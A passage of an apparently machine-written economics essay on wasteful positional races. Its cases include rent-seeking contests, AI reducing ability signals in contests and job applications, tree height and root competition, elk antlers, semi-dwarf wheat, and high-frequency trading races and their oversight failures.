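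Tullock offered two explanations for low spending on lobbying. First, voters and the press punish open favours, so politicians hand them out in roundabout ways. His example was bus drivers who are kept employed driving nearly empty buses because paying them to do nothing would cause a scandal. Second, lobbyists tend to work for groups whose members all share the benefit, and each member would rather let the others pay. Later economists added that some rivals dislike risk, don't know how many opponents they have, or value the prize less than others do. In the example above, inequality between the rivals was enough to reduce spending from 50 to 44.4 when only one had AI.

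Laboratory experiments point the other way. People in them usually spend more than the model predicts, by about 30 percent in one experiment that Dickson and colleagues cite. Their explanation for both patterns is that people value extra winnings less as they win more. In the simplest version of their model, the dissipation is

(*n* − 1)/*n* × *v*′(*Z*/*n*),

where *Z* is the prize and *v*′(*Z*/*n*) is the value of one more dollar to someone who already has an equal share. When the prize is small, that dollar matters a lot and rivals can spend more than the prize is worth in money. When it is large, they spend much less. They prove that this switch happens if the value of extra winnings falls steeply enough, but the size of prize at which it happens depends on the function chosen for *v*.

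The cost of effort does not appear in this formula either. The Tullock paradox is therefore evidence against high dissipation, but much weaker evidence against the claim that lowering that cost leaves equal rivals no better off.

How much effort changes the outcome affects how much oversight rivals will give up. Suppose two rivals spend only 8 percent of a prize of 100 because effort hardly changes the outcome, which corresponds to *r* = 0.16. Halving one rival's costs is then worth only about 2.8 to that rival, so neither would accept a larger oversight loss to get it. But spending can also be low when effort matters a great deal. New Jersey's lawyers greatly improved their clients' chances, and the fees were low probably because one lawyer did most of what several could have done. Rivals will hurry to take an inexpensive step with a large effect, so low spending is reassuring only when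 someone has checked the reason for it.

### Leads that last and leads that don't

Rivals may also spend less because one of them falls behind and gets discouraged. In a best-of-three contest for a prize of 100, with *r* = 1 in each round, each rival spends 16.4 on the first round. The winner then spends 14.1 on the second, but the loser, who must now win twice in a row, spends only 4.7. The contest ends after the second round three times in four. Total spending averages 64, which is more than the 50 spent in a single-round contest but well below the value of the prize.

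*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this discouragement persists in much longer contests. Two players in a tug-of-war, where one must get a certain number of wins ahead, never come close to spending the full value of the prize, however large the required lead. The same is true of best-of-N contests of any length. Early wins count permanently in both, so a lucky start can give one player a lead that the other no longer thinks worth fighting.

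Spending approaches the whole prize when leads build slowly and can be lost suddenly. If the prize goes to the first player to win, say, 20 rounds in a row, a single defeat wipes out the leader's progress, so the other player always has a reason to continue. Deng and colleagues prove more generally that nearly the entire prize is spent if, and only if, it is almost certain that each player will at some point be in a nearly hopeless position before the contest ends. They suggest that markets can work this way when new technology keeps displacing the leader, and give the example of Nokia, whose dominance in basic mobile phones did not carry over to smartphones.

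These theorems are about two players and don't involve AI. How they apply to AI depends on whether early delegators can keep their lead, which varies between fields. If every new AI model lets stragglers catch up, rivals could spend almost everything they stand to win on keeping pace. If early users build up data or experience that others can't copy, the losers will give up sooner and waste less, but the ranking will not return to what it was.

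### When AI helps with only part of the work

Rent-seeking models usually treat effort as waste, which suits lobbying better than research or design. If a rival's effort is useful to someone else, making it easier to produce can do good even though the rivals keep no more than before. In the example with a prize of 100, each rival's effort doubles from 25 units to 50 once both have AI, so a customer who values that effort gets twice as much, but there is no such gain if the added effort is useless to others.

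*Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of effort. Creative effort, such as framing a problem or devising a new method, is more productive for more able people and is what the contest organiser wants. Mechanical effort, such as writing standard code or trying hundreds of settings, works equally well for everyone, and AI makes it more productive. The organiser sees only the combined performance and awards prizes by rank.

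The model has two thresholds for AI capability. Below the lower one, abler competitors perform better on average, so the ranking still reveals ability. Above the upper one, mechanical effort is so productive that nobody puts in creative effort, and everyone's expected performance is the same. Between the two, less able competitors perform alike on average, while the ablest still do better. As AI improves, it therefore gradually erases the ranking by ability, which helps weaker competitors and hurts both the stronger ones and the organiser. This contradicts the step in the cancellation argument at which ranks return to roughly where they were.

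In a contest, the least able people add only mechanical effort to what they would do working alone, while abler people who already use both mechanical and creative effort add more of both. Qiu and colleagues recommend tasks that need more creative work and prizes that rise more steeply toward the top ranks.

These results follow from general assumptions about how effort turns into performance. The most doubtful assumption is that AI makes only mechanical work more productive. If AI can also frame the problem and devise the method, the division between the two kinds of effort no longer matches what people contribute.

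Their evidence comes from 28 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. A language model counted the creative and mechanical techniques in nearly 1,500 of the contestants' programs. Higher-rated contestants used about 50 percent more creative techniques but about the same number of mechanical ones, and they scored roughly 4 percent higher. This supports the distinction between creative and mechanical effort, but it can't test the prediction that rankings collapse, because the contests took place between 2010 and 2021, before ChatGPT.

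### A penalty that nobody pays

Rivals can also be stuck using too much AI when there is no prize, only a penalty for falling behind. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models workers who lose income if their output is below average. The "debt" is the stock of work that people have produced with AI and could not check or reproduce themselves. In equilibrium all workers are identical, so they all produce the average and none is penalized.

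A penalty could have a large effect even if nobody ever incurs it. Suppose using AI adds 1 to a worker's output now but takes away 1.5 later through lost skill, and anyone who falls 1 below average loses 1 as a penalty. If everyone else uses AI, a worker loses 0.5 overall by using it and 1 by refusing. So everyone uses it and ends up 0.5 worse off, though an observer would see no penalties. This kind of penalty can keep a race going, but something else has to start it, because if nobody used AI, the first worker to use it would lose 0.5 and get no reward for being above average.

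Meng concludes that people adopt more AI than is good for society and gives three causes: this arms race, the risk that many users' AI systems fail at once, and the loss of a shared pool of people able to catch mistakes. The formal argument supports the last two much better than the first. Meng calculates each worker's choice as though the arms-race penalty were zero, and derives the excess adoption from the shared risk and the lost skill. The arms race appears only as an extra term in the tax Meng proposes to correct the problem. To prove that the penalty itself causes over-adoption, Meng would have to show why workers end up all using AI when the outcome where nobody uses it is also stable.

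In the paper's simulations, hidden risk builds up over 80 periods without a crisis, while people grow more confident. Meng chose the parameters, including how fast skills fade and how fast the debt compounds, so the simulations illustrate how the mechanism could work but can't be used to estimate the size of the danger.

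## Tall trees, large antlers and short wheat

Lawyers and lobbyists compete because they expect to gain by it. Plants and most animals don't calculate this way, but natural selection can lead them to the same result. A trait spreads if it helps individuals leave more offspring than their neighbours, even if the population is worse off once every member has it.

### The height race among trees

A forest receives the same sunlight whether its canopy is 10 metres up or 40. A tree that is slightly taller than its neighbours catches light that would have reached them, so it produces more seed and tall trees become common. Once the neighbours are equally tall, each tree gets the same light as before but has a longer trunk to build and maintain. In the payoff table, new value *g* is close to zero, the captured light is the transfer *s*, and the resources used to grow and maintain the extra wood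 take the place of *L*.

The builders in the first section either delegated or did not, but trees can always grow a little taller. Suppose a tree among equals gets 100 units of energy from light. It gains 5 units for each metre by which it exceeds its neighbours and loses 5 for each metre by which it falls short. A trunk of *y* metres costs *y*²/8, so each metre costs more than the last, because a taller trunk must also be thicker. In a forest of height *Y*, the tree keeps

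100 + 5(*y* − *Y*) − *y*²/8.

When a tree is *y* metres tall, growing one more metre gains it 5 units of light and uses about *y*/4 units to make the wood. The tree therefore benefits from growing until it is 20 metres tall, where the two amounts are equal. Each earlier metre at first gained more light than its wood used, but that gain disappeared once every tree had grown as tall. Each tree now uses 50 units on its trunk and has 50 left. If all the trees were 10 metres tall, each would have 87.5 left, but they would not stay at that height, because a tree that added an eleventh metre would gain 5 units and use only 2.6.

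The race stops sooner if trees share less of their light. The University of Texas at Austin's *Competitive games among plants* gives an example by the ecologist Farrior in which taller and taller plants take over until none has anything left for reproduction. If each plant instead holds part of its space to itself, extra height partly shades its own leaves and brings only half the benefit. The plants then stop growing taller while they can still reproduce, though less than they could. In the forest above, halving the benefit to 2.5 units a metre would stop the race at 10 metres.

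Falster and Westoby (2003), in *Plant height and evolutionary games*, reviewed 14 models of this kind and concluded that arms races explain why vegetation is taller than is efficient for growth. The models predict that plants will be taller where leaves are denser, and that a plant will grow for a while before it produces seed. But only one of the 14 predicts a mix of heights, which most real vegetation has. Shrubs and ferns, for example, live under tall trees without competing with them for height. The models therefore explain the height of the canopy better than they explain which plants compete to reach it, much as the contest model with ten rivals allowed several to drop out.

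Height has uses besides catching light. *Why Trees Are Tall*, a blog post, points out that wind carries seeds a distance proportional to the tree's height, so a tree twice as tall scatters its seeds over four times the area. Wider scattering creates some new value, since thinly spread seeds are harder for animals to eat in bulk. The benefit is also partly positional, because a seed that lands in a clearing keeps another tree's seedling out.

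### Roots in shared soil

Competition for height is hard to test in a forest, but experimenters can test competition for soil by choosing which plants share it. Gersani, Brown and colleagues (2001), in *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition*, grew some soybean plants in their own soil and others in pairs that shared twice as much soil and nutrients, so the resources per plant were the same. The sharers grew 85 percent more root, while the plants with their own soil produced 30 percent more seed, so sharing reduced a plant's seed by about 23 percent. Sharers had fewer pods (7.66 against 8.70), fewer seeds in each pod and slightly smaller seeds. Total plant weight did not differ, so the sharers had moved growth from seed to root.

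Gersani and colleagues' model resembles Tullock's lottery, with roots in place of tickets. A plant's share of the nutrients equals its share of the roots, but each added root also increases the total uptake, by less and less as roots fill the soil. A new root therefore collects some nutrients that no plant would have reached and takes others from the neighbour.

Cabal (2022) reconstructed the model with numbers in *Root tragedy of the commons*. A plant with its own soil grows 2.62 units of root, a plant that shares with one other grows 3.02, and one that shares with nine others grows 3.40. By the model's equations, the net gain per plant falls from 0.340 to 0.333 and then to 0.313. (Cabal prints 0.233 and 0.203 for the shared soils, but those figures don't follow from the equations and parameters in the paper.) The losses are small because most of what an extra root collects adds to the plants'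 combined total. For two plants at the density that would be best for both, only 17 percent of an extra root's return is positional. The soybeans lost much more, but Cabal chose the parameters to match the original paper's graphs, not to fit soybeans.

Semchenko, Hutchings and John, in *Challenging the tragedy of the commons in root competition*, object that the plants sharing soil in the experiment had more room to grow as well as a neighbour, and that space alone can affect growth. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *No neighbour-induced increase in root growth of soybean and sunflower*, gave every plant 4.5 litres of soil and separated the plants in each pot with either a plastic film or a fine mesh that let water and nutrients through. Soybeans grew the same amount of root and seed with either barrier, and sunflowers grew less with the mesh.

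Cabal replies that two identical plants draw down the nutrients equally on both sides of a mesh, so hardly any cross it. If so, the mesh experiment shows that soybeans don't react to the mere presence of a neighbour, but it doesn't test what they do when they share nutrients. Chen and colleagues concede that their plants may have shared the nutrients only partly. The objection about space still stands and is hard to test, because a lone plant with twice the soil gets either twice the nutrients or the same amount at half the concentration. Among other species, peas and common beans grew extra roots beside neighbours in some experiments but not in others, and oats grew no extra roots. The case for wasteful competition is therefore weaker for roots than for height.

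### Elk antlers

In *The Darwin Economy* (2011), Frank compares wasteful competition among people to the antlers of bull elk. Bulls fight over females and many never mate, so having larger antlers than a rival is a great advantage. But in an interview, Wilson and Frank's *Sorry Adam Smith, the Father of Economics is Charles Darwin*, Frank explains that the antlers span four feet and weigh forty pounds, and that wolves can easily surround a bull they have chased into the woods. If every bull's antlers shrank by half, the same bulls would win the fights and all of them would escape more easily. Selection does limit antler size, since no antlers are forty feet wide, but nothing ensures that the limit is the best size for the bulls.

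A review of the book, Slate's *Libertarians With Antlers* (2011), objects that all evolution is positional. Frank thinks that speed in gazelles, unlike large antlers, benefits the species as well as the individual. But when one gazelle gets faster, the cheetah eats a slower one, and cheetahs get faster too. This is a good objection to the gazelle example, but it doesn't refute the point about antlers, because a trait can spread through relative success and still leave the group better or worse off once everyone has it.

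The review also says that few predators will risk facing a bull's antlers, and later evidence supports this. Metz, Emlen and colleagues (2018), in *Predation shapes the evolutionary traits of cervid weapons*, studied wolves and elk in Yellowstone National Park. Bulls shed their antlers each year at different times, so in March some still have them and others do not. When wolves met a group of bulls, the odds of an attack were almost ten times as high if at least one bull had shed its antlers. This estimate comes from only 37 groups, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 60. A comparison of 216 bulls killed by wolves with 460 living ones also showed that wolves preferred bulls without antlers, even though those bulls tended to be in better condition.

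Antlers therefore protect bulls from wolves as well as helping them against rivals. But Metz and colleagues compared bulls with antlers to bulls without any, whereas Frank proposed halving the antlers, and half-sized antlers might deter wolves nearly as well. Part of the protection is also positional. In mixed groups the wolves tended to attack the antlerless bulls, so one bull's antlers may only shift the attack to another bull.

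Antlers also carry information. The New York Times' *Extravagant Results of Nature's Arms Race* quotes the biologist Douglas Emlen, who writes that the most elaborate weapons rarely do real damage but reveal even subtle differences in size and condition. Males can lock horns, judge each other's strength and part uninjured. Halving every pair of antlers would preserve the ranking but also halve the differences, so more disputes might end in injury. Frank is probably right that bulls would do better with smaller antlers, but he doesn't measure how much smaller, and the best size is clearly not zero.

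### Short wheat as the reverse experiment

Wheat plants compete for light as trees do, but breeders choose varieties by the yield of the whole field, so a plant that shades its neighbours has no advantage if the field produces less grain. *Biomass Allocation Responses to Root Interactions in Wheat Cultivars* calls height the most widely recognized "selfish" attribute of crops. In the 1960s and 1970s, breeders introduced two genes from a Japanese variety, Norin 10, that make the stem less responsive to a growth hormone, so the plant grows shorter. By the late 1990s, more than 70 percent of the wheat varieties grown worldwide carried one of these genes, according to *The Impact of the Wheat Rht-B1b Semi-Dwarfing Allele on Photosynthesis*.

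Short wheat could yield more because the plant may put less into its stem and more into grain, and because it is less likely to fall over (lodging), so farmers can give it more fertiliser. In *Genetic improvements in winter wheat yields since 1900*, Austin, Bingham and colleagues (1980) isolated the first effect by holding the plants up with nets and growing old and new varieties side by side at two levels of nitrogen. At both levels, the two best new wheats yielded close to 40 percent more than a variety from 1908. Total dry weight was similar, so the gain came mainly from a higher harvest index, which is grain's share of the combined weight of grain and straw.

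Lupton (1982), in *Recent advances in cereal breeding*, gives the range across varieties released up to 1980:

| | Older varieties | Newer varieties |
|---|---|---|
| Straw height | 142 cm | 80 cm |
| Harvest index | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Grain yield, tonnes per hectare | 5.7 | 8.7 |

The harvest index rose by 42 percent, while the total weight implied by these figures rose by only about 8 percent. Most of the extra grain therefore came from wheat putting a larger share of its growth into grain, as the theory of a height race predicts.

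In a later comparison, *Old and modern wheat cultivars compared on the Broadbalk wheat experiment*, Austin, Ford and colleagues (1993) supported some plants and left others unsupported. The modern variety yielded 52 percent more grain over three years, and lodging did not appear to reduce the old variety's yield. The two had virtually the same total weight at any given level of nitrogen, but the modern variety's lead in grain grew as nitrogen increased.

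On farms, fertiliser raised yields a great deal. British wheat yields rose from 2.4 tonnes per hectare in 1946 to 5.7 in 1980, while nitrogen use rose from 20–30 kilograms per hectare to 150 or more. Lupton credits breeders with about half of the increase. The other half came from changes in farming, including fertiliser, weedkillers and fungicides. Some of that second half also depends on short stems, because sturdy wheat made heavy fertiliser use practical.

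Even the 40 to 50 percent gain under nets overstates what ending the height race achieved, because varieties released decades apart differ in many genes. *Stacked mutations in wheat homologues of rice SEMI-DWARF1* describes the yield of plants with a dwarfing gene as "similar or even increased" compared with that of tall lines. Lupton describes a cross in which plants with one of the genes outyielded plants of the same height without it, perhaps because the gene also increased the number of ears or grains. The geneticists who studied that cross recommended breeding "tall dwarfs". Beyond some point, making wheat shorter may reduce the yield, which would mean that some of its height was useful for more than competing with other plants.

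Keeping a field of wheat short also requires enforcement. A tall wheat plant or a tall weed would still take light from its short neighbors, so farmers sow uniform seed and kill the weeds.

### Where the comparison with delegation fails

Selection works on heritable traits over generations, while a firm can copy a rival's AI system within weeks. Firms and states can also foresee where a race will end and agree to stop. Frank makes this point in the Taipei Times (2009), where he writes that elk would have good reason to vote for smaller antlers but cannot, whereas people ban steroids in sport and limit working hours. But foresight can also speed up a race, since a firm that expects its rivals to delegate has a reason to go first.

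We also can't infer from biology how many human rewards depend on rank. Vromen (2012) notes in *Challenging the Libertarian Mind* that natural selection rewards relative success, but it doesn't follow that people care only about relative position. Trees and elk show that gains can cancel without greed or miscalculation, but we need evidence about AI users' own markets and institutions to know how often this happens among them.

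Another difference could make delegation worse. A tree supplies all the resources for its own trunk, which eventually stops the height race. A firm that gives up oversight may leave customers or the public to bear some of the harm. Suppose outsiders had to supply a fifth of the resources for each trunk in the earlier example. Trees would then grow to 25 metres instead of 20, and the total resources used per tree would rise from 50 to 78. Outsiders would supply about 16 of that. The trees would be worse off too, keeping 37.5 each instead of 50, because supplying less per metre would lead them all to grow taller.

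## High-frequency trading: a race between machines that has been measured

In the 1990s, people still handled most trades in financial markets. Computers now handle nearly all of them, and high-frequency trading firms compete to have the fastest computers. In part of this business, speed helps a firm only if it is faster than its rivals. Economists have measured the gaps between firms in millionths of a second.

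### Latency arbitrage

A market maker is a firm that continually offers to buy a security at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap between the two prices, called the spread, is the market maker's income and the investor's cost of trading. Suppose a market maker offers to sell shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index at $100.01. S&P 500 futures then jump in Chicago, so each share in the fund is now worth $100.05. The market maker's computer sends a message to cancel the offer, while other firms' computers send orders to buy at the old price and make 4 cents a share. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so the market maker avoids the loss only if its cancellation arrives before the other firms' orders. Trading at the out-of-date price is called latency arbitrage, or "sniping" among traders, where latency means the delay before a message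 arrives.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race on the design of the exchange. Because the exchange processes messages one at a time, a firm can profit from news even if every firm sees it at the same instant. Suppose news makes one firm's offer out of date, and five equally fast rivals try to trade on the offer before the firm can cancel it. The firm cancels in time only one time in six. Doubling everyone's speed doesn't change those odds.

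Faster trading also doesn't change the profit at stake. Budish and colleagues compared S&P 500 futures with a fund tracking the same index from 2005 to 2011. The two prices moved together almost perfectly from minute to minute, but not from one millisecond to the next, so brief gaps kept opening between them. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, reports that the median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, yet the profit from each gap stayed constant. Faster firms closed the gaps sooner, but the profit depended on how far prices had moved. The total profit from this one pair of securities was about $75 million a year.

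Firms paid a lot to stay in the race. In 2010 a new $300 million cable cut the time a message took to travel between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and trading firms reportedly paid up to $300,000 a month to use it. A few years later, microwave towers and lasers had made the cable seem obsolete. Firms also rent space for their servers beside the exchanges' servers, and the exchanges measure the connecting cords so that no firm's is a few feet shorter than another's.

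### Races on the London Stock Exchange

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) studies these races using the London Stock Exchange's full record of messages, which the UK's financial regulator obtained with its legal powers. The record contains 2.2 billion messages about the shares of 350 large companies on 43 trading days in 2015. It includes the exchange's replies to firms that were too late, so it identifies the losers. Ordinary market data don't reveal the races, because they contain no trace of a firm that tries to snipe and arrives too late.

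Aquilina and colleagues counted an event as a race when at least two participants tried to trade at the same price or cancel an order there, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The second message also had to arrive too soon after the first to be a reaction to it. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process a message, and the fastest traders needed at least another 29 microseconds to respond, so the window for a race averaged about 200 microseconds.

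The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Messages arriving at random would have produced fewer than four apparent races a day. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. Races in a typical FTSE 100 share took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about a fifth of its trading.

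Six firms had more than 80 percent of both the wins and the losses. The firm with the most wins came first in 21 percent of races and was the first loser in 18 percent, while the next firm came first in 18 percent and was the first loser in 27 percent. Among these leaders, gains from speed largely cancel out. But firms outside the six rarely won, and they posted 58 percent of the offers that snipers traded against. A race can therefore leave a few leaders roughly level with one another and well ahead of everyone else. Nine weeks of data can't show whether the same six stayed ahead.

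The average race was worth only about £2, and in roughly a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. Together, the races were worth about £132,000 a day, or 4 pence for every £1,000 traded. Applied to trading volumes around the world, this rate gives about $5 billion a year. For 2020, when the pandemic made trading unusually heavy and volatile, the estimate is about $7 billion. These totals assume that other stock markets resemble London's, and they leave out currencies, bonds and futures. They also don't include what firms spent to win the races, so they don't show how much of the winnings went on competing.

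Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of liquidity (what investors pay to trade immediately) by 17 percent. To illustrate the calculation with made-up numbers, suppose a market maker quotes prices 1 penny above and below a share's value, and news moves that value by 5 pence at a time. In an hour, 80 ordinary investors trade one share each, which earns the market maker 80 pence. Another 16 people trade because they privately know that the price is about to move, and 4 snipers react to public news. Each of these 20 trades costs the market maker 4 pence, so the losses total 80 pence and the market maker breaks even.

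Without the snipers, the market maker could break even by quoting 0.83 pence from the share's value, 17 percent less than before. Dividing the snipers' profit of 16 pence by the 96 pence that everyone else pays in spread also gives 17 percent. Aquilina and colleagues did this same division with real figures.

The results depend heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race:

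| | Within 50 microseconds | Main estimate | Within 3 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races per day in a FTSE 100 share | 297 | 537 | 800 |
| Share of all trading that happens in races | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Cut in the cost of liquidity if races ended | 7% | 17% | 42% |
| Worldwide prize in 2018 | $2.3 billion | $4.8 billion | $8.4 billion |

A longer window includes slower firms that were also racing, but it also counts some messages that may have been reactions to the first one. Even the lowest estimate is a large sum, though ordinary savers would hardly notice their share.

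In the builders' payoff table, the transfer *s* came from a rival. Here much of it ultimately comes from investors, because market makers widen their spreads to cover what they lose to snipers.

### When nobody can step in

Nobody can approve or stop an order in a race that lasts 46 microseconds, so people can only set limits beforehand and look for mistakes afterwards. Two well-known accidents happened when such limits were missing or badly chosen, though neither began as a latency race.

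On 6 May 2010, a firm set out to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion, when traders were already nervous about Europe's economy. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the trader could have managed the sale personally but used an algorithm. The algorithm sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, the economist Pete Kyle argues that this "hot potato" trading increased the volume and so made the algorithm sell faster. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by roughly 1,000 points during the day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*. The futures price began to recover after an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile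 Exchange paused trading for five seconds.

Kyle also argues that high-frequency traders held too few contracts to have caused the crash or prevented it. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US futures regulator, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". The Flash Crash is therefore weak evidence that the speed race is harmful. It is better evidence about the seller's decision to delegate, since a person watching the price collapse would probably have sold more slowly.

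Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how it happened. Knight had stopped using a piece of trading code in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the function this code used to determine when an order was complete, and didn't retest the code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on only seven of eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, a signal meant for the new software activated the old code on the eighth server. The old code kept sending orders without counting what Knight had already bought or sold, and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, the Los Angeles Times reported in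 *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Knight's main loss of oversight was that its staff no longer understood their own system well enough to correct it. Slow human reflexes don't explain the trading loss, since forty-five minutes is long enough for someone to switch off a server. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error, but the e-mails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the open and couldn't quickly tell where it came from. The account where the trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, gave no automatic warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy.

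In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10 percent. These moves also hurt some other traders, who paid more or received less than they otherwise would have, while others got better prices.

Regulators responded to the Flash Crash with limits that machines can apply. The earlier *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for brief, standardized halts when prices move too violently, and the SEC later approved such circuit breakers for individual shares. In November 2010 the SEC also adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits before they reach the market. The rule was already in force when Knight failed, and Knight had broken it. The $12 million fine was small compared with the trading loss, and even the risk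 of such a loss hadn't persuaded Knight to install adequate controls.

Requiring every firm to run checks can also remove a competitive reason to skip them. Half the London races had a winning margin of 46 microseconds or less. If only one firm added a 46-microsecond check, it would lose about half of the races it had been winning. If all its rivals had to add an equally slow check, it would still win those races.

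### Market-making without the race

Aquilina and colleagues accept that the switch from people to computers clearly reduced trading costs, but note that most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The speed race continued long after that. This timing suggests that later gains in speed did much less for investors than the original switch, though markets were also changing in other ways.

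Speed can make a market maker more useful. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) cites a model by Jovanovic and Menkveld in which market makers who can update their prices quickly are more willing to trade because they run less risk of trading at an outdated price. In London, however, firms used their speed mostly to snipe, and cancellations won only about 10 percent of races. Two of the six leading firms supplied about 1.5 times as many shares in races as they took, while the other four took five times as many as they supplied. No single figure therefore describes how much of high-frequency trading is positional, since sniping is almost entirely positional, quoting prices to investors creates value, and the same firm may do both.

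Budish and colleagues propose separating the two with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trades them all together at one price. A market maker usually has time to cancel an out-of-date offer before the auction. If several firms still want to buy at the old price, they have to outbid one another, which pushes the price toward the share's new value. Being 5 microseconds faster helps only if the news arrives in the last 5 microseconds of the interval, which happens about one time in 20,000. Computers can go on quoting prices to investors, and market makers can offer narrower spreads because they no longer have to cover losses to snipers.

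In a letter to the futures regulator, Budish and colleagues add that batching should make small flash crashes less likely, because more shares would be on offer near the current price. Batching wouldn't restore human oversight, since the tenth of a second between batches is still too short for a person to review an order.

The predicted saving of 17 percent comes from a model applied to the London data, not from observing an exchange that switched to batch auctions. All 13 US stock exchanges still used continuous trading in 2020, according to *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2020). Aquilina and colleagues point out that the firms profiting from the race have a strong incentive to keep it going. Those firms might all gain from an agreement to spend less on speed, but batch auctions would also remove the profits they race for.

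## Job applications written and screened by AI

Job applicants, like the traders in London, compete for a prize that doesn't grow when they try harder. But their effort can help the employer see who would do the job well. AI saves applicants much of that effort, but it can also destroy the information the effort gave the employer.

### Why employers read cover letters

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an act that takes effort can reveal ability even if it produces nothing else, an idea now called costly signalling. The act has to take less effort for abler people. Suppose a letter tailored to a particular job improves an applicant's chances enough to be worth an hour's work. A programmer who understands the job can write one in 20 minutes, but a programmer who doesn't needs two hours. Only the first writes one, so the employer can use the letter to identify who understands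 the job. If AI writes it in seconds for both, both send one and the employer learns nothing from it. In the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Benzell and Fradkin compare such signals to a tribe's requirement that new members kill a lion, which no longer shows who is tough once the tribe has guns.

Signalling uses up part of the reward it brings, so ending it might save some of that reward. Suppose an applicant of ability *θ* gains *θ* if employers recognise that ability, and loses *a*/*θ* in effort by writing a letter of quality *a*. Employers can tell everyone apart if each applicant writes a letter of quality *θ*²/2. Someone of ability 10 then writes a letter of quality 50, which uses 5 in effort and leaves a net gain of 5. To be taken for someone of ability 12, they would need a letter of quality 72, which would use 7.2 in effort and leave only 4.8.

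Everyone in this example spends half of what recognition is worth to them. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* proves that, for a broad class of cases, the share is

*β* / (*β* + *σ*),

where *β* is the percentage by which the reward rises when perceived ability rises by 1 percent, and *σ* is the percentage by which the cost of a given letter falls when actual ability rises by 1 percent. Both are 1 in the example. If AI halved everyone's costs, everyone would write letters twice as good and spend as much as before, as in Tullock's lottery. If AI mainly helped weak writers, so that *σ* fell to 0.25, applicants would spend 80 percent. The spending stops only when ability no longer makes writing any easier, and then the letters carry no information either. Whether that is a good bargain depends on the applicants. The paper finds that the information is worth its cost when they differ widely in ability,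 or when abler people have a large advantage in producing the signal.

### What happened to letters on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, a website where people around the world bid for short jobs. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to 61,000 coding jobs, which were posted between January 2021 and July 2024 with budgets of $30 to $250. Each application consists of a price and a short letter. A language model scored how closely each letter addressed the job. A letter received no credit for tailoring if the worker had pasted nearly the same text into another application.

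Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, tailoring a letter more by one standard deviation (a typical difference between letters) helped a worker as much as bidding about $26 less. The average bid was $149. In the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth $15.

This happened even though the letters' scores became more spread out, because a high score no longer meant much. In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Among letters written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored. Tailoring also stopped predicting whether a hired worker would get five stars. Time spent still predicted it, but employers can't see how long an applicant took.

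Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market, estimated it from applications sent before ChatGPT, and simulated what would happen if letters took no effort to write and no longer signaled ability. Employers in the simulation hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Abler workers tended to want more money, so they often lost out when employers had little besides price to judge by. Wages fell by 5 percent. Workers as a group ended up 4 percent worse off, even though they no longer spent any time on letters. Employers gained less than 1 percent, because lower wages slightly more than offset the weaker hires, and the combined surplus of workers and employers fell by 1 percent.

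If this is right, job applicants do not return to their original ranks, much as in Qiu and colleagues' contest model. The most able applicants would lose some of their advantage over the least able.

Nobody has observed these results in a real market, however. They come from data that predate the change, and they describe letters that give employers no information, whereas letters in 2024 still had more than half of their old value. Employers had also found a substitute in reputation scores. A score one standard deviation higher was worth as much to them as a $28 lower bid before ChatGPT and a $46 lower bid afterwards. The proportion of jobs that led to a hire was 97 percent of its old level, and the completion rate was 99 percent of its old level.

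AI may have hidden some bad hiring by helping weaker programmers finish their jobs. If it did, hiring the most capable programmer also matters less than it used to. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, found signs of this on Upwork, a similar website. In the job categories most exposed to AI, workers' skills, credentials and reputation became 7.8 percent less important in predicting who got work, compared with unexposed categories, and price became 1.1 percent more important. They suggest that clients now see workers as more interchangeable. If ability does matter less, Galdin and Silbert's simulation would overstate the loss, because it holds the value of ability at its old level.

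### A small gain for those who had the tool

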